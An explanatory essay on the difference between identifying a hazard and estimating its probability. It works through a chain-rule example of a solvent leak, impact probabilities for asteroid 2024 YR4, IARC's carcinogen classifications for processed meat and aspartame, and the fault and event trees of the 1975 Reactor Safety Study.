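# Identifying a hazard and estimating its probability: what risk maps can and cannot show

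## Hazard, risk map and probability: the basic concepts

Risk assessment means working out what could cause harm, how it could do so, how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. Governments and companies apply it to chemicals, nuclear reactors, floods, earthquakes, laboratory work with viruses and, more recently, artificial intelligence. It includes two tasks that people often confuse, describing how something could cause harm and estimating the probability that it will. An analyst can describe the route to a disaster in great detail and still have almost no basis for estimating its probability. The question is how much such a description helps in estimating the probability, and what else an estimate needs.

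### Hazard and risk

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone crossing it. Someone in a rowboat runs a great risk, while someone aboard the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one. Kaplan and Garrick wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards. The fraction can't be used for calculation, but it shows that adding safeguards reduces a risk and never eliminates it. They counted awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger than one who does not.

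Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the popular formula that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of one death both come to one expected death, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence, kept separate. In *Notes on Risk Assessment, I*, the Bristol statistician Rougier (2016) distinguishes risk from "riskiness". Risk is a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each size of loss, and riskiness is the average loss, which he offers as a single-number summary of the curve.

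### Three questions, and the one that a map answers

Kaplan and Garrick broke risk down into three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? To answer them, an analyst draws up a list of scenarios and writes beside each one its probability and its damage. The risk is then the entire list, which in their notation is

R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}

where s_i is the i-th scenario, p_i its probability and x_i its consequence. The definition has lasted: Paté-Cornell's account of quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, published in 2025, still cites it. In a footnote Kaplan and Garrick added that anyone who strikes out the middle column, and keeps only scenarios and consequences, has a description of the hazard.

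A *risk map* is a diagram or ordered list of the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm. (It has nothing to do with the geographical maps that show flood or earthquake zones.) Each step is a *link*, the claim that one event can lead to the next. The fault trees and event trees of reactor engineers are elaborate risk maps, but a map can be as plain as a numbered list. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a factory keeps a poisonous solvent in a tank beside a river, and that a town downstream drinks the river water. One map of the danger over the coming year has five links:

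1. The tank leaks.
2. The solvent gets past the wall around the tank.
3. It reaches the river before the staff can stop it.
4. The waterworks fails to detect it.
5. People in the town drink enough of it to fall ill.

The list is useful because it shows the factory five places where it could break the sequence and gives critics specific claims to challenge. A chemist, for example, might reply that the solvent would evaporate long before it reached the town. But the list answers only the first of Kaplan and Garrick's questions. It would be the same whether tanks of this type leaked every other year or once in ten thousand years. It also does not give the consequences in a usable form, since "fall ill" could mean three upset stomachs or three thousand deaths.

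### From links to a number: the chain rule

To get a probability out of the map, somebody has to put a probability on each link and combine them. The numbers must be *conditional probabilities*: the probability of an event given that stated earlier events have happened. Rougier (2013), in *Quantifying hazard losses*, gives the standard rule. The probability of A, once B has turned out to be true, is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. Multiply both sides by the probability of B, and the rule becomes

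P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B)

where the upright bar means "given". Applied again and again, the rule covers a path of any length. For the five events of the solvent map, E1 to E5, the probability that all of them happen is

P(E1) × P(E2 | E1) × P(E3 | E1, E2) × P(E4 | E1, E2, E3) × P(E5 | E1, E2, E3, E4).

This is the *chain rule*: the probability of a whole path is the product of each link's probability given the earlier ones.

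If an analyst assigns each link a probability of 0.5, given that the earlier links have occurred, the probability that the tank leaks is 1/2. The probability that it leaks and the solvent also gets past the wall is 1/4. Including the solvent reaching the river lowers the probability to 1/8, including the failure at the waterworks lowers it to 1/16, and including illness in the town lowers it to 1/32, or about 3.1%.

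Multiplying the five numbers gives 3.1% for the path, and anyone who accepts those numbers and the ordinary axioms of probability must accept that result. The links don't have to be independent of one another, provided each number is conditional on the earlier links having occurred. The result can be wrong if an analyst uses a number that isn't conditional in this way. For example, if link 4 uses the rate at which the waterworks misses a contaminant in an ordinary week, but the storm that split the tank has also cut the power to the monitors, the product will be too low.

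Everything else in the 3.1% is assumption, most obviously the value given to each link. With 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same map gives 59%. A judgement of 0.5 also often means little more than "I have no idea", and multiplying five such judgements gives a figure whose decimal place makes it look like a finding.

The number of links is also an assumption, though a less visible one. An analyst could split link 3 in two, so that the solvent first reaches a drain and then runs from the drain into the river. If link 3 had a probability of 0.5, the probabilities of the two new links should multiply to 0.5, which makes each about 0.71 if they are equal. An analyst who assigns 0.5 to both out of habit halves the answer to 1.6%, even though nothing about the factory has changed.

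Finally, 3.1% is the probability of this path alone, but the town's residents care about being poisoned by any path. For example, a lorry carrying the same solvent could overturn on a bridge upstream. If the five judgements are right, the probability of illness from the solvent is therefore at least 3.1%, and the map does not show how much higher it might be.

### A doubtful value and a missing route

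An analyst can be unsure how often the wall would fail to hold a leak, and also whether the map has the right links. More information about the wall will help only with the first question.

Kaplan and Garrick proposed a thought experiment for expressing uncertainty about a frequency. In it, the factory runs for an enormous number of years, and someone counts how often each scenario occurs. Nobody knows what the count would be, but an analyst can state how confident she is in each possible answer. She might be 90% sure, for instance, that the frequency is no higher than some figure. Her estimate then becomes a curve over possible frequencies, which is wider when she has less evidence.

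The width matters even when the best guess is the same, because it affects how far new evidence should move the estimate. Suppose two analysts both give the wall 0.5, a figure that doesn't show how much evidence each has. One has records of a hundred leaks, fifty of which got past walls like this one. The other has no records and regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then a leak occurs and gets past the wall. By the usual arithmetic of updating, the analyst without records should move from 0.5 to about 0.67. The analyst with records, if he also regarded every value as equally likely before reading them, should move only to about 0.505.

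Doubt about the map concerns its *completeness*, or whether it includes all the important routes to the harm. For example, even a thousand tests of the wall would not reveal that the lorry on the bridge is another route. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this problem because critics had raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's 1975 estimate of accident risks at nuclear power plants. In their paraphrase, the critic says that any analysis can cover only a finite number of the infinitely many possible scenarios, and that he worries about the ones left out.

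One of their two replies was that the same defect affects every alternative. If a country does not build reactors, it will do something else, and the list of what could go wrong with that will also be incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice. That is correct, but the alternatives may differ in how much their lists leave out. An old technology's list may leave out less, because its unexpected failures have had decades to occur.

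The other reply was to add a row labelled "other" to the list and estimate its probability in the same way as the rest. The analyst always has one piece of evidence about this row, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. If something had, the analyst would have moved it to its own row. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then shows how much the absence of past events should lower the estimate.

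How much a clean record reveals about unlisted accidents depends on its length. Suppose these accidents strike at random and at a constant rate. The chance of ten years without one is about 90% if the rate is one in a hundred years, and about 99% if it is one in a thousand. Ten clean years therefore barely distinguish the two rates. After a thousand clean years, added up over many similar plants, the chances are about 0.005% and 37%, so the higher rate is hard to believe. The "other" row, which covers unlisted accidents, therefore works for an industry with a long history. For a new hazard the clean record is short, and the probability in that row has to be whatever the analyst believed at the start. Rougier warns that an analysis in terms of probability can leave the false impression that it has covered all the uncertainty, and a small number in a row labelled "other" could easily give that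 impression.

### Where a probability comes from

A number on a link can come from an observed frequency, from a tested physical model or from judgement.

The simplest way to estimate a probability is from observed frequency. Kaplan and Garrick use the example of a turbine that shuts down unexpectedly at a power plant. The analyst counts the shutdowns at that plant, divides by the years of operation, and adds the experience of similar turbines at similar plants. Somebody has to decide which plants are similar, so even a count involves a choice. Rougier lists further difficulties with floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards. Conditions change, so losses in a small old town are a poor guide to losses in the city that has replaced it. The records are short, and the next event will probably be unlike any in the catalogue. A manager deciding whether to build a flood wall is also asking about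 a situation that the records do not contain.

A physical model can fill some of the gaps in the record. For example, engineers can use equations for how waves travel through rock to simulate an earthquake that has not happened. Such a model is worth trusting if people have checked its predictions against real events that could have proved them wrong. Without those checks, its results depend on the judgement of the people who built it.

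When there is neither a useful count nor a tested model, a probability can only express a person's degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick give such a belief a definite meaning by imagining a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Somebody who puts the probability of an event at 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing, blindfold, a coupon numbered 632 or lower. They were impatient with people who refuse to use probability because they lack data, since they thought a lack of data is exactly what probability is for. They are right that a decision has to rest on something, but defining what 0.632 means gives no reason to think that the person who chose it is good at estimating probabilities.

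A *measured probability* comes from observed frequencies, or from a tested physical model fed with observations. A *judged probability* states the degree of belief of a person or a group. The distinction matters when two people disagree. With a measured probability, they can compare data and methods and find the source of the difference. On a judged link, two experts can read the same papers and give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, with no procedure for resolving the disagreement. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes as saying that two reasoners with the same total background knowledge must assign the same probabilities, but Jaynes was describing idealised reasoners. Kaplan and Garrick would have resisted a sharp distinction, since they define every probability as expressing a state of knowledge. Rougier similarly remarks that the probability distribution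 of a loss is a human construct that does not exist in nature and is only partly tied to the record of the past.

### A measured probability: asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how much work it can take to estimate a single probability. A telescope in Chile first detected the object, which is about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. The first calculations gave it a probability of about 0.05% of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review of the episode for NASA. Three groups, at NASA, the European Space Agency and in Italy, made the calculation independently, and their results were within 20% of one another.

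Estimating the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 will hit Earth in 2032 starts with telescope images, each of which gives the asteroid's position against the stars at a known time. A program searches for the orbit with the smallest overall discrepancy from these positions. Because every position has some error, many slightly different orbits fit almost equally well. Kennedy (2025) explains in *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* that analysts draw a large sample of these possible orbits, usually about 100,000. They run each one forward to 2032 under the gravity of the Sun, the Moon, the planets and the largest asteroids, with corrections for general relativity. The impact probability is the share of sampled orbits that hit Earth. On 14 February 2025, it was about 2.1%.

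The number of sampled orbits limits how small a probability the method can detect. *Non-gravitational Perturbations and Virtual Impactors* (2014) describes a run for another asteroid, 2009 FD, in which a million sampled orbits could resolve probabilities down to about one in a million. For rarer impacts, simply counting the sampled orbits that hit becomes inefficient. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley, 2021) describes a newer NASA system that first finds the small region of possible orbits that lead to an impact and then concentrates its samples there.

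By mid-February the analysts knew the asteroid's velocity to within about 0.3 metres per second. By 2032, that small uncertainty would spread its possible positions along a line more than 340,000 kilometres long. Earth's diameter is 12,756 kilometres, a little under 4% of that length, so comparing these lengths alone gives a rough impact probability of a few per cent. The exact figure depends on where Earth lies along the line, because more of the possible orbits pass near the middle than near the ends.

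The same geometry explains why the probability rose before it fell. When the line was ten times as long, Earth covered less than 0.4% of it. Each new observation shortened the line, so Earth took up a larger share of it as long as it stayed on the line. The probability passed 1% on 27 January (Farnocchia, 2025, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*) and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February (Borzych). Then the line became so short that it no longer reached Earth. By 20 February the probability was below 1%, and further observations soon reduced it to nearly zero.

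Kennedy describes the rise in impact probability as expected, but it is expected only in the sense that such rises are common for asteroids that will pass fairly close. Analysts should not predict a rise for any particular asteroid, because if they could tell in advance that its probability was going to rise, they ought to raise it at once. Borzych also notes that impact probabilities usually fall as observations accumulate.

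The peak estimate for the asteroid, 3.1%, happened to equal the estimate for the solvent path. The asteroid estimate involved only one link and relied on hundreds of observations and a law of motion that astronomers have tested for centuries. Two more days of work brought it below 1%. The solvent estimate combines five judgements and will change only if someone revises one of them.

Farnocchia provides an independent check on the asteroid figure, estimating that impacts of this size occur about once every 5,000 years on average. If impact probabilities are sound, roughly one in a hundred warnings that reach 1% should end in an impact, so such a warning should come about once every 50 years.

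The calculation still involves choices, because some observatories report more accurate positions than others and the program has to give each a weight. Vavilov, Liu and Hestroffer (2025), in *Reweighting the Observations*, stress that the reliability of the fitted orbit depends strongly on these weights. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) recomputes the impact probability of 2024 YR4 with revised weights. The three groups' early figures differed only slightly, but the higher European ones put the asteroid at level 1 of the Torino scale, which ranks impact hazards from 0 to 10, while NASA's at first left it at 0.

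Completeness also depends on scale. The spread of orbits for 2024 YR4 covered practically every way the asteroid could hit Earth on this date. But the catalogue of threatening asteroids was plainly incomplete, because no one discovered 2024 YR4 until two days after it had flown past Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon.

### The Moon, and the value of one more look

Earth was no longer in danger, but part of the shrunken line still lay across the Moon. The asteroid then faded from view, and NASA's estimated probability of a lunar impact in 2032 stayed at 4.3% for most of a year. Ground-based telescopes would not have seen the asteroid again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail for a reader to check the result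 by hand.

The asteroid's predicted position is measured along one axis of a plane through Earth. Before the new images, it was −269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000. The asteroid would hit the Moon if its true position lay between −260,500 and −257,870, a band 2,630 kilometres wide. Assuming a bell curve with that centre and spread, the probability of impact was about 4.2%, which agrees with NASA's figure. After the new images, the predicted position was −280,610 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 720. The nearest edge of the band is now about 28 standard deviations away, so the probability of a lunar impact is effectively zero. The asteroid should pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800.

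Astronomers now knew the asteroid's path more precisely, as NASA pointed out when it announced the result, but the path itself had not changed. The 4.3% estimate had not been a mistake either. Webb found the asteroid only half a standard deviation from where the old orbit had placed it, so the old uncertainty range had fairly reflected what astronomers knew at the time. De Wit and colleagues also tested an effect their model left out, the faint push an asteroid receives as it radiates heat, and found that it would widen the uncertainty by only 5%.

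De Wit and colleagues then imagined a smaller asteroid on the same orbit, about 10 metres across. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, when its estimated probability of hitting Earth was still above 1%. Without a space telescope, astronomers could not have lowered that estimate, even if the asteroid was going to miss Earth. They expect more such cases as new surveys find smaller objects, whose impact probabilities will stay above zero because nobody can observe them long enough to rule out an impact.

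## Carcinogen lists: naming a hazard without estimating a risk

Experts at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), decide whether something can cause cancer but leave it to others to estimate the probability that it will. For asteroid 2024 YR4, by contrast, nobody doubted that an impact would do damage, and the work went into estimating the probability of an impact.

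Soon after it was founded in 1965, IARC began to receive requests for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. Since the 1970s it has answered them with a series of reports called the Monographs. Their subjects, which IARC calls agents, include chemicals, viruses, radiation, foods and occupations such as house painting. The rules for the series are in a Preamble, which also appears in IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025). The Preamble defines a cancer hazard as "an agent that is capable of causing cancer" and a cancer risk as "an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur" at some level of exposure, and the Monographs deal only with hazards.

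### How IARC sorts agents

For each volume, IARC convenes a Working Group of outside scientists, who meet in Lyon for about eight days. They review studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in laboratory animals, and evidence about how the agent acts on cells and tissues (its mechanism), then grade each body of evidence. Human evidence is "sufficient" if people exposed to the agent get more cancer and the scientists can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding occurs when something else that goes along with the exposure, such as smoking, explains the extra cancer. Human evidence is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the scientists cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence. The combination of grades determines the group in which IARC classifies the agent.

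| Group | IARC's description | Usual grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Limited evidence in humans, together with sufficient evidence in animals or strong evidence of mechanism |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | Only one of those three findings |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Evidence that fits no other group |

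An agent can enter Group 1 without sufficient human evidence if the animal evidence is sufficient and there is strong evidence of a carcinogenic mechanism in exposed people. Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*, count 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A and 329 in Group 2B.

IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that an agent causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. A very potent but little-studied chemical could be in Group 2B, while a weak one studied for decades is in Group 1. If new studies later lead IARC to move the potent chemical to a higher group, it will be no more dangerous than before. According to IARC, the words "probably" and "possibly" "have no quantitative significance", so "probably carcinogenic" does not mean a better than even chance that the agent causes cancer. Agents are often in Group 3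 because the research on them has large gaps, so being in that group does not mean that an agent is safe.

A single label can also cover findings of different strength for different cancers. In 2025 a Working Group put automotive gasoline in Group 1 because it found sufficient evidence for bladder cancer and one form of leukaemia in adults. Pasqual and colleagues report that the evidence was only limited for the most common childhood leukaemia, a difference the label does not show.

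### Processed meat: from 18% to an absolute risk

In October 2015 a Working Group of 22 experts put processed meat, such as bacon, ham and sausages, in Group 1 because it causes colorectal (bowel) cancer. Tobacco smoking was already in Group 1, and newspapers highlighted the comparison. Cancer Research UK's *Watch our Google Hangout about meat and cancer risk* (2015) called it rather misleading, since equally strong evidence does not imply an equally large effect. WHO's *Cancer* (2015) attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco. Those totals depend partly on how many people have each habit, so they don't show how dangerous either one is for one person.

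To estimate one person's risk, we can start with the relative risk, which is the risk among people with an exposure divided by the risk among people without it. IARC's *Red Meat and Processed Meat* (2018) takes its figures from an analysis of ten cohort studies, which follow people for years and record who falls ill. The relative risk of colorectal cancer was 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.28) for each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily, which is the source of the widely reported 18% increase.

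The same analysis gave a relative risk of 1.17 for each 100 grams of red meat a day, yet the experts put red meat in Group 2A. For processed meat, 12 of the 18 cohort studies had found a positive association. For red meat, 7 of 14 had, and several of the larger studies had found none, so the experts could not rule out chance, bias or confounding. The difference in group reflects how consistent the evidence was and does not measure the difference in danger.

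An 18% increase means little until someone says what it is an increase on. The National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance*, which draws on American cancer registries, puts the lifetime probability of a colorectal cancer diagnosis at about 3.9%. For somebody who eats an extra 50 grams of processed meat a day, roughly two rashers of bacon, the calculation is

3.9% × 1.18 ≈ 4.6%

The increase is 0.7 percentage points. Out of 1,000 people, 39 would get the disease anyway, and eating bacon daily would add about seven cases. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 1.18 gives a range of four to eleven additional cases.

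This is a rough calculation. The 3.9% is an average for a population that already eats processed meat, so it's too high a baseline for somebody who eats none. If the average American ate 50 grams a day, a person who ate none would have a risk of about 3.3%, and the difference would be 0.6 points instead of 0.7. The calculation also assumes that processed meat causes the whole 18% increase. The Working Group concluded that processed meat causes some colorectal cancer, but other habits of people who eat a lot of it could still explain part of the measured association.

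Still, it is an estimate of risk, and getting there took several inputs that "Group 1" does not include:

- **Baseline.** Cancer Research UK's *Bowel cancer statistics* gives a lifetime risk of 1 in 17 for British men and 1 in 20 for British women. The same 18% then adds about eleven cases per 1,000 men and nine per 1,000 women. Baselines also change over time. In the longest-running American registries, new cases fell from 66.6 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 36.2 in 2023, after adjustment for age. An 18% increase would have meant about 12 extra cases per 100,000 in the first of those years and about 6.5 in the last.
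- **Dose.** If each further 50 grams multiplies the risk by 1.18 again, then 100 grams a day adds about 15 cases per 1,000 Americans. For a slice of ham once a week, somebody has to know or assume what happens at very low doses. The data did not allow the experts to say whether a safe level exists, and IARC's rules bar its Working Groups from extrapolating below the range of the data.
- **Exposure.** A health ministry also needs to know how many people eat how much. Among people who eat processed meat, the average is about 50 to 100 grams a day in most countries with data, but the share of people who eat it ranges from 2% to 65%. That alone could make the number of extra cases per head more than thirty times as high in one country as in another.

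Some of these figures are in IARC's volume on meat, and a patient reader can find them there. But the classification does not depend on them. Processed meat would be in Group 1 whether it raised the risk by 18% or by 500%, as long as the evidence was equally good. (In practice a large effect is easier to establish than a small one, so evidence and size are not wholly unrelated.)

### Aspartame: two committees, one set of studies

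Two international committees evaluated aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks, in the summer of 2023. An IARC Working Group of 25 experts met from 6 to 13 June, according to IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame*. JECFA, the food additives committee run jointly by WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, met two weeks later. They announced their results together in July, in *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). IARC put aspartame in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake, the amount it considers safe to consume every day, at up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

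The limit for a 70-kilogram adult is 2,800 milligrams of aspartame a day. A can of diet drink contains 200 or 300 milligrams, so this person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed it, assuming no aspartame from other foods.

To some readers, this looked like one part of the UN contradicting another. The usual explanation is that IARC assesses hazard and JECFA assesses risk, so a substance can be a carcinogen and still be safe in small amounts. That is true in general. It fits bacon, an established carcinogen with a small effect, but IARC had not established that aspartame is a carcinogen. Its experts found limited evidence linking aspartame to one type of liver cancer in humans, which is enough for Group 2B on its own under IARC's rules. The evidence from animals and on mechanism was also limited. Mary Schubauer-Berigan of the Monographs programme said that more research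 was needed on whether aspartame poses a cancer hazard at all.

JECFA, by contrast, had to decide whether the evidence justified lowering the limit. It judged the evidence of a link with cancer in humans "not convincing" and left the limit unchanged. The joint release describes Group 2B in almost the same words, as a category for human evidence that is limited but not convincing. So the committees more or less agreed about the studies. Someone can consistently think that the liver cancer findings deserve a better study but are too weak to justify a new limit. The two positions would have conflicted if IARC had found, say, sufficient evidence of extra liver cancer among people who drink two cans a day.

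Neither result is a probability. The release describes JECFA's assessments as determining the probability of a harm at given levels of exposure, but it gives no probability of cancer at any intake. The acceptable daily intake is a limit for regulators and manufacturers, and drinking a fifteenth can would not suddenly make someone ill. The calculation for bacon cannot be repeated for diet cola because there is no accepted figure for how much, if at all, each can raises the risk of liver cancer.

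### Regulating by hazard or by risk

Critics complain that the categories mislead the public, and there is good evidence of confusion. Ingredients Network's *JECFA expert committee reconfirms aspartame safety at approved levels* (2023), a report for the food trade, opens by attributing IARC's "limited evidence" finding to JECFA. In *Some clarifications on red meat and cancer*, published in Science in the net, the scientist who coordinated the epidemiology group on red meat described a range of misunderstandings and complained that journalists do not always read a press release to the end. IARC's press release (2015) did say that an individual's risk from processed meat "remains small". Saracci, writing from IARC in *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* (2017), lists confusing "hazard" with "risk" among four things that can distort hazard identification.

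IARC's own wording is part of the explanation, along with careless journalism. Until 2019 the full title of the Monographs included the phrase "evaluation of carcinogenic risks", and the volume on meat came out under that title. An older Preamble, from volume 92, described the series as the first step in carcinogenic risk assessment, with quantitative estimation as the second. IARC changed the title in 2019 to "identification of carcinogenic hazards" and published an infographic on the difference between hazard and risk in June 2024 (IARC, 2024). But it kept the category names, which still use "probably" and "possibly", ordinary English words for probability. Pasqual and colleagues confirm that the Preamble has not changed since 2019. The critics seem to be right about these names, because IARC could grade evidence just as well without those words.

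The other complaint is that a government that acts on the hazard class alone will treat everything in Group 1 alike, whatever the dose and whoever is exposed. Before the aspartame meeting, the United States made a related argument in a letter to WHO, saying that a JECFA review would do more for food safety than an IARC one. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* quotes the letter in an attack on IARC. In Britain, the Food Standards Agency's chief scientific adviser took JECFA's result as support for the permitted levels and welcomed the call for better studies, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC and JEFCA summary on aspartame*.

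IARC replies that a hazard has to be identified before anyone can estimate its risk. It makes no recommendations on regulation, but it holds that finding a hazard should lead to some action, either directly or through a risk assessment. It also names hazards whose risks look low in some settings, because low exposures may be widespread and exposure in many populations has not been measured. Waiting for those measurements could delay a risk assessment for a long time.

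The reply is reasonable, since few people will fund a study of how much cancer a substance causes until someone suspects that it causes cancer. But the two steps are less separate than the reply suggests. For processed meat, cohort studies provided both the evidence of a hazard and the 18% estimate. The separation matters more when the evidence comes mainly from animals, because estimating the risk then requires extrapolating from high doses in rats to low doses in people. *IARC Monographs*, a commentary by scientists from several disciplines who support the programme, examines claims that Working Groups are biased and overlook weaknesses in studies, and finds the claims unconvincing. Even if the commentary is right, governments need more than a fair procedure for identifying hazards to decide which ones to restrict.

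Sunbeds are the best case for acting directly on a hazard classification. IARC put ultraviolet tanning devices in Group 1 in 2009, and restrictions and bans followed. *Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme*, which otherwise criticizes IARC's terms, cites a meta-analysis that found a significant fall in indoor tanning after the restrictions. This is evidence that exposure fell, but it doesn't show how many cancers were prevented.

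Sunbed users lose little more than a tan if the devices are banned, so a government may not need to know whether sunbeds cause a hundred cancers or ten thousand before it acts. Restricting red meat is a harder decision because, as IARC's director said in 2015, it has nutritional value, and governments would need risk assessments to balance the benefits against the risks. The more people stand to lose from a restriction, the more a government needs to know about dose, exposure and baseline risk before imposing it. IARC plans to evaluate cannabis smoking in November 2026, and governments that have legalised the drug will need those figures whichever group IARC puts it in. Regulators who use capability thresholds for AI models, which also identify hazards, must likewise decide whether to act before estimating the risk.

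## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study: putting numbers on a risk map

American reactor regulators once had a hazard without a reliable probability, much like what IARC provides for carcinogens. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that in 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then oversaw nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). It admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

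In 1972 the AEC set out to replace the poll with a calculation based on a detailed map of the ways a reactor core could melt.

### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with one failure in the plant and runs forward in time, branching at each safety system according to whether the system works. A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted event, such as the failure of a safety system, and works backward to the smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to cause the event above it, and an OR gate joins failures that can each cause it alone.

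In a hypothetical reactor, a large cooling pipe breaks about once in 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling must then flood the core, or the fuel melts. If the fuel melts, the containment building has a 90% chance of keeping the radioactivity in.

The analyst still needs the probability that emergency cooling fails. There are no records of the whole system failing, but there are records for its parts. The water leaves a tank through a single valve, which sticks shut once in 10,000 attempts. It then passes through either of two pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. One working pump is enough. The fault tree therefore has an AND gate for the pumps:

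0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

and an OR gate above it, because either a stuck valve or the loss of both pumps would stop the water:

0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

(Strictly, the analyst should subtract the chance that both happen, which is one in 100 million.) With this number the event tree is complete.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9998 | about 1 in 1,000 years |
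| Core melts, building holds | 0.001 × 0.0002 × 0.9 | about 1 in 5.6 million years |
| Core melts, building leaks | 0.001 × 0.0002 × 0.1 | 1 in 50 million years |

An event that happens once in 50 million years is too rare to observe, so the calculation estimates its probability by multiplying the probabilities of failures that are common enough to count. This step is the method's great attraction, but it is also where the method is most vulnerable to error.

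### One flood and two pumps

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the failure of one pump reveals nothing about the other. But suppose both pumps stand in the same basement, and that one time in 1,000 the basement is under water when the plant needs them. Each pump still fails once in 100 attempts overall, with flooding now responsible for a tenth of its failures. The probability that both fail is then

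0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

or nearly 11 times the earlier figure. Core melts become about six times as frequent, at roughly one in 850,000 years.

The analyst used the wrong conditional probability in the chain rule. Once the first pump has failed, the second fails about 11% of the time, not 1%, because the first failure may mean that the basement is flooded. Testing each pump on its own would never reveal this, since each would still fail once in 100 attempts.

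A third pump in the basement would hardly help. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the chance of losing them all to one in a million, but a flood could disable all three, so the chance stays at about one in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and usually deal with it by putting one pump somewhere else.

### What the study did

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, applied these trees to American power reactors. The NRC had taken over the project from the AEC that January. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, puts the cost at $3 million and adds that some AEC officials wanted the fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

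The analysts used event trees to define thousands of accident paths, then fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems on those paths would fail. The estimates used failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves, along with rates of operator and maintenance errors. Too few failures had occurred at reactors to calculate many of these rates, so the analysts also used data from other industries, and relied on engineers' judgement where they had no data. To estimate deaths, they examined 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data.

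Adding up the paths to a melted core gave a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors expected in the country by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The NRC study gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty factor of 5 either way. Over 30 years of running 100 reactors, 1 in 20,000 implies a 14% chance of at least one core melt, and applying the uncertainty factor gives a range of 3% to 53%.

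The estimate could not have come from operating experience. Reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the usual 95% standard, that record rules out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, which is 300 times the study's estimate. For any lower figure, the study had to rely on its event and fault trees.

The estimated risk of early deaths among the public was lower still, because most core melts would cause none. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors combined, the same as the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city. Those comparisons left out later cancers. For an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year, the study estimated about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades.

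Rasmussen's team also argued that its map was nearly complete. A large release requires melted fuel, the team knew the physics of how fuel melts, and it had screened thousands of paths. It conceded that it could not prove that it had every path, but thought it unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the total. The argument has some force, because a map in which every route passes through one event is easier to check than an open-ended list. But knowing that the fuel has to melt doesn't tell an analyst how many ways there are to melt it. (Psychologists later tested how well people notice what a fault tree leaves out.)

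### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group that was led by the physicist Harold Lewis and included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds, a factor of 5, were "greatly understated". They did not propose another factor.

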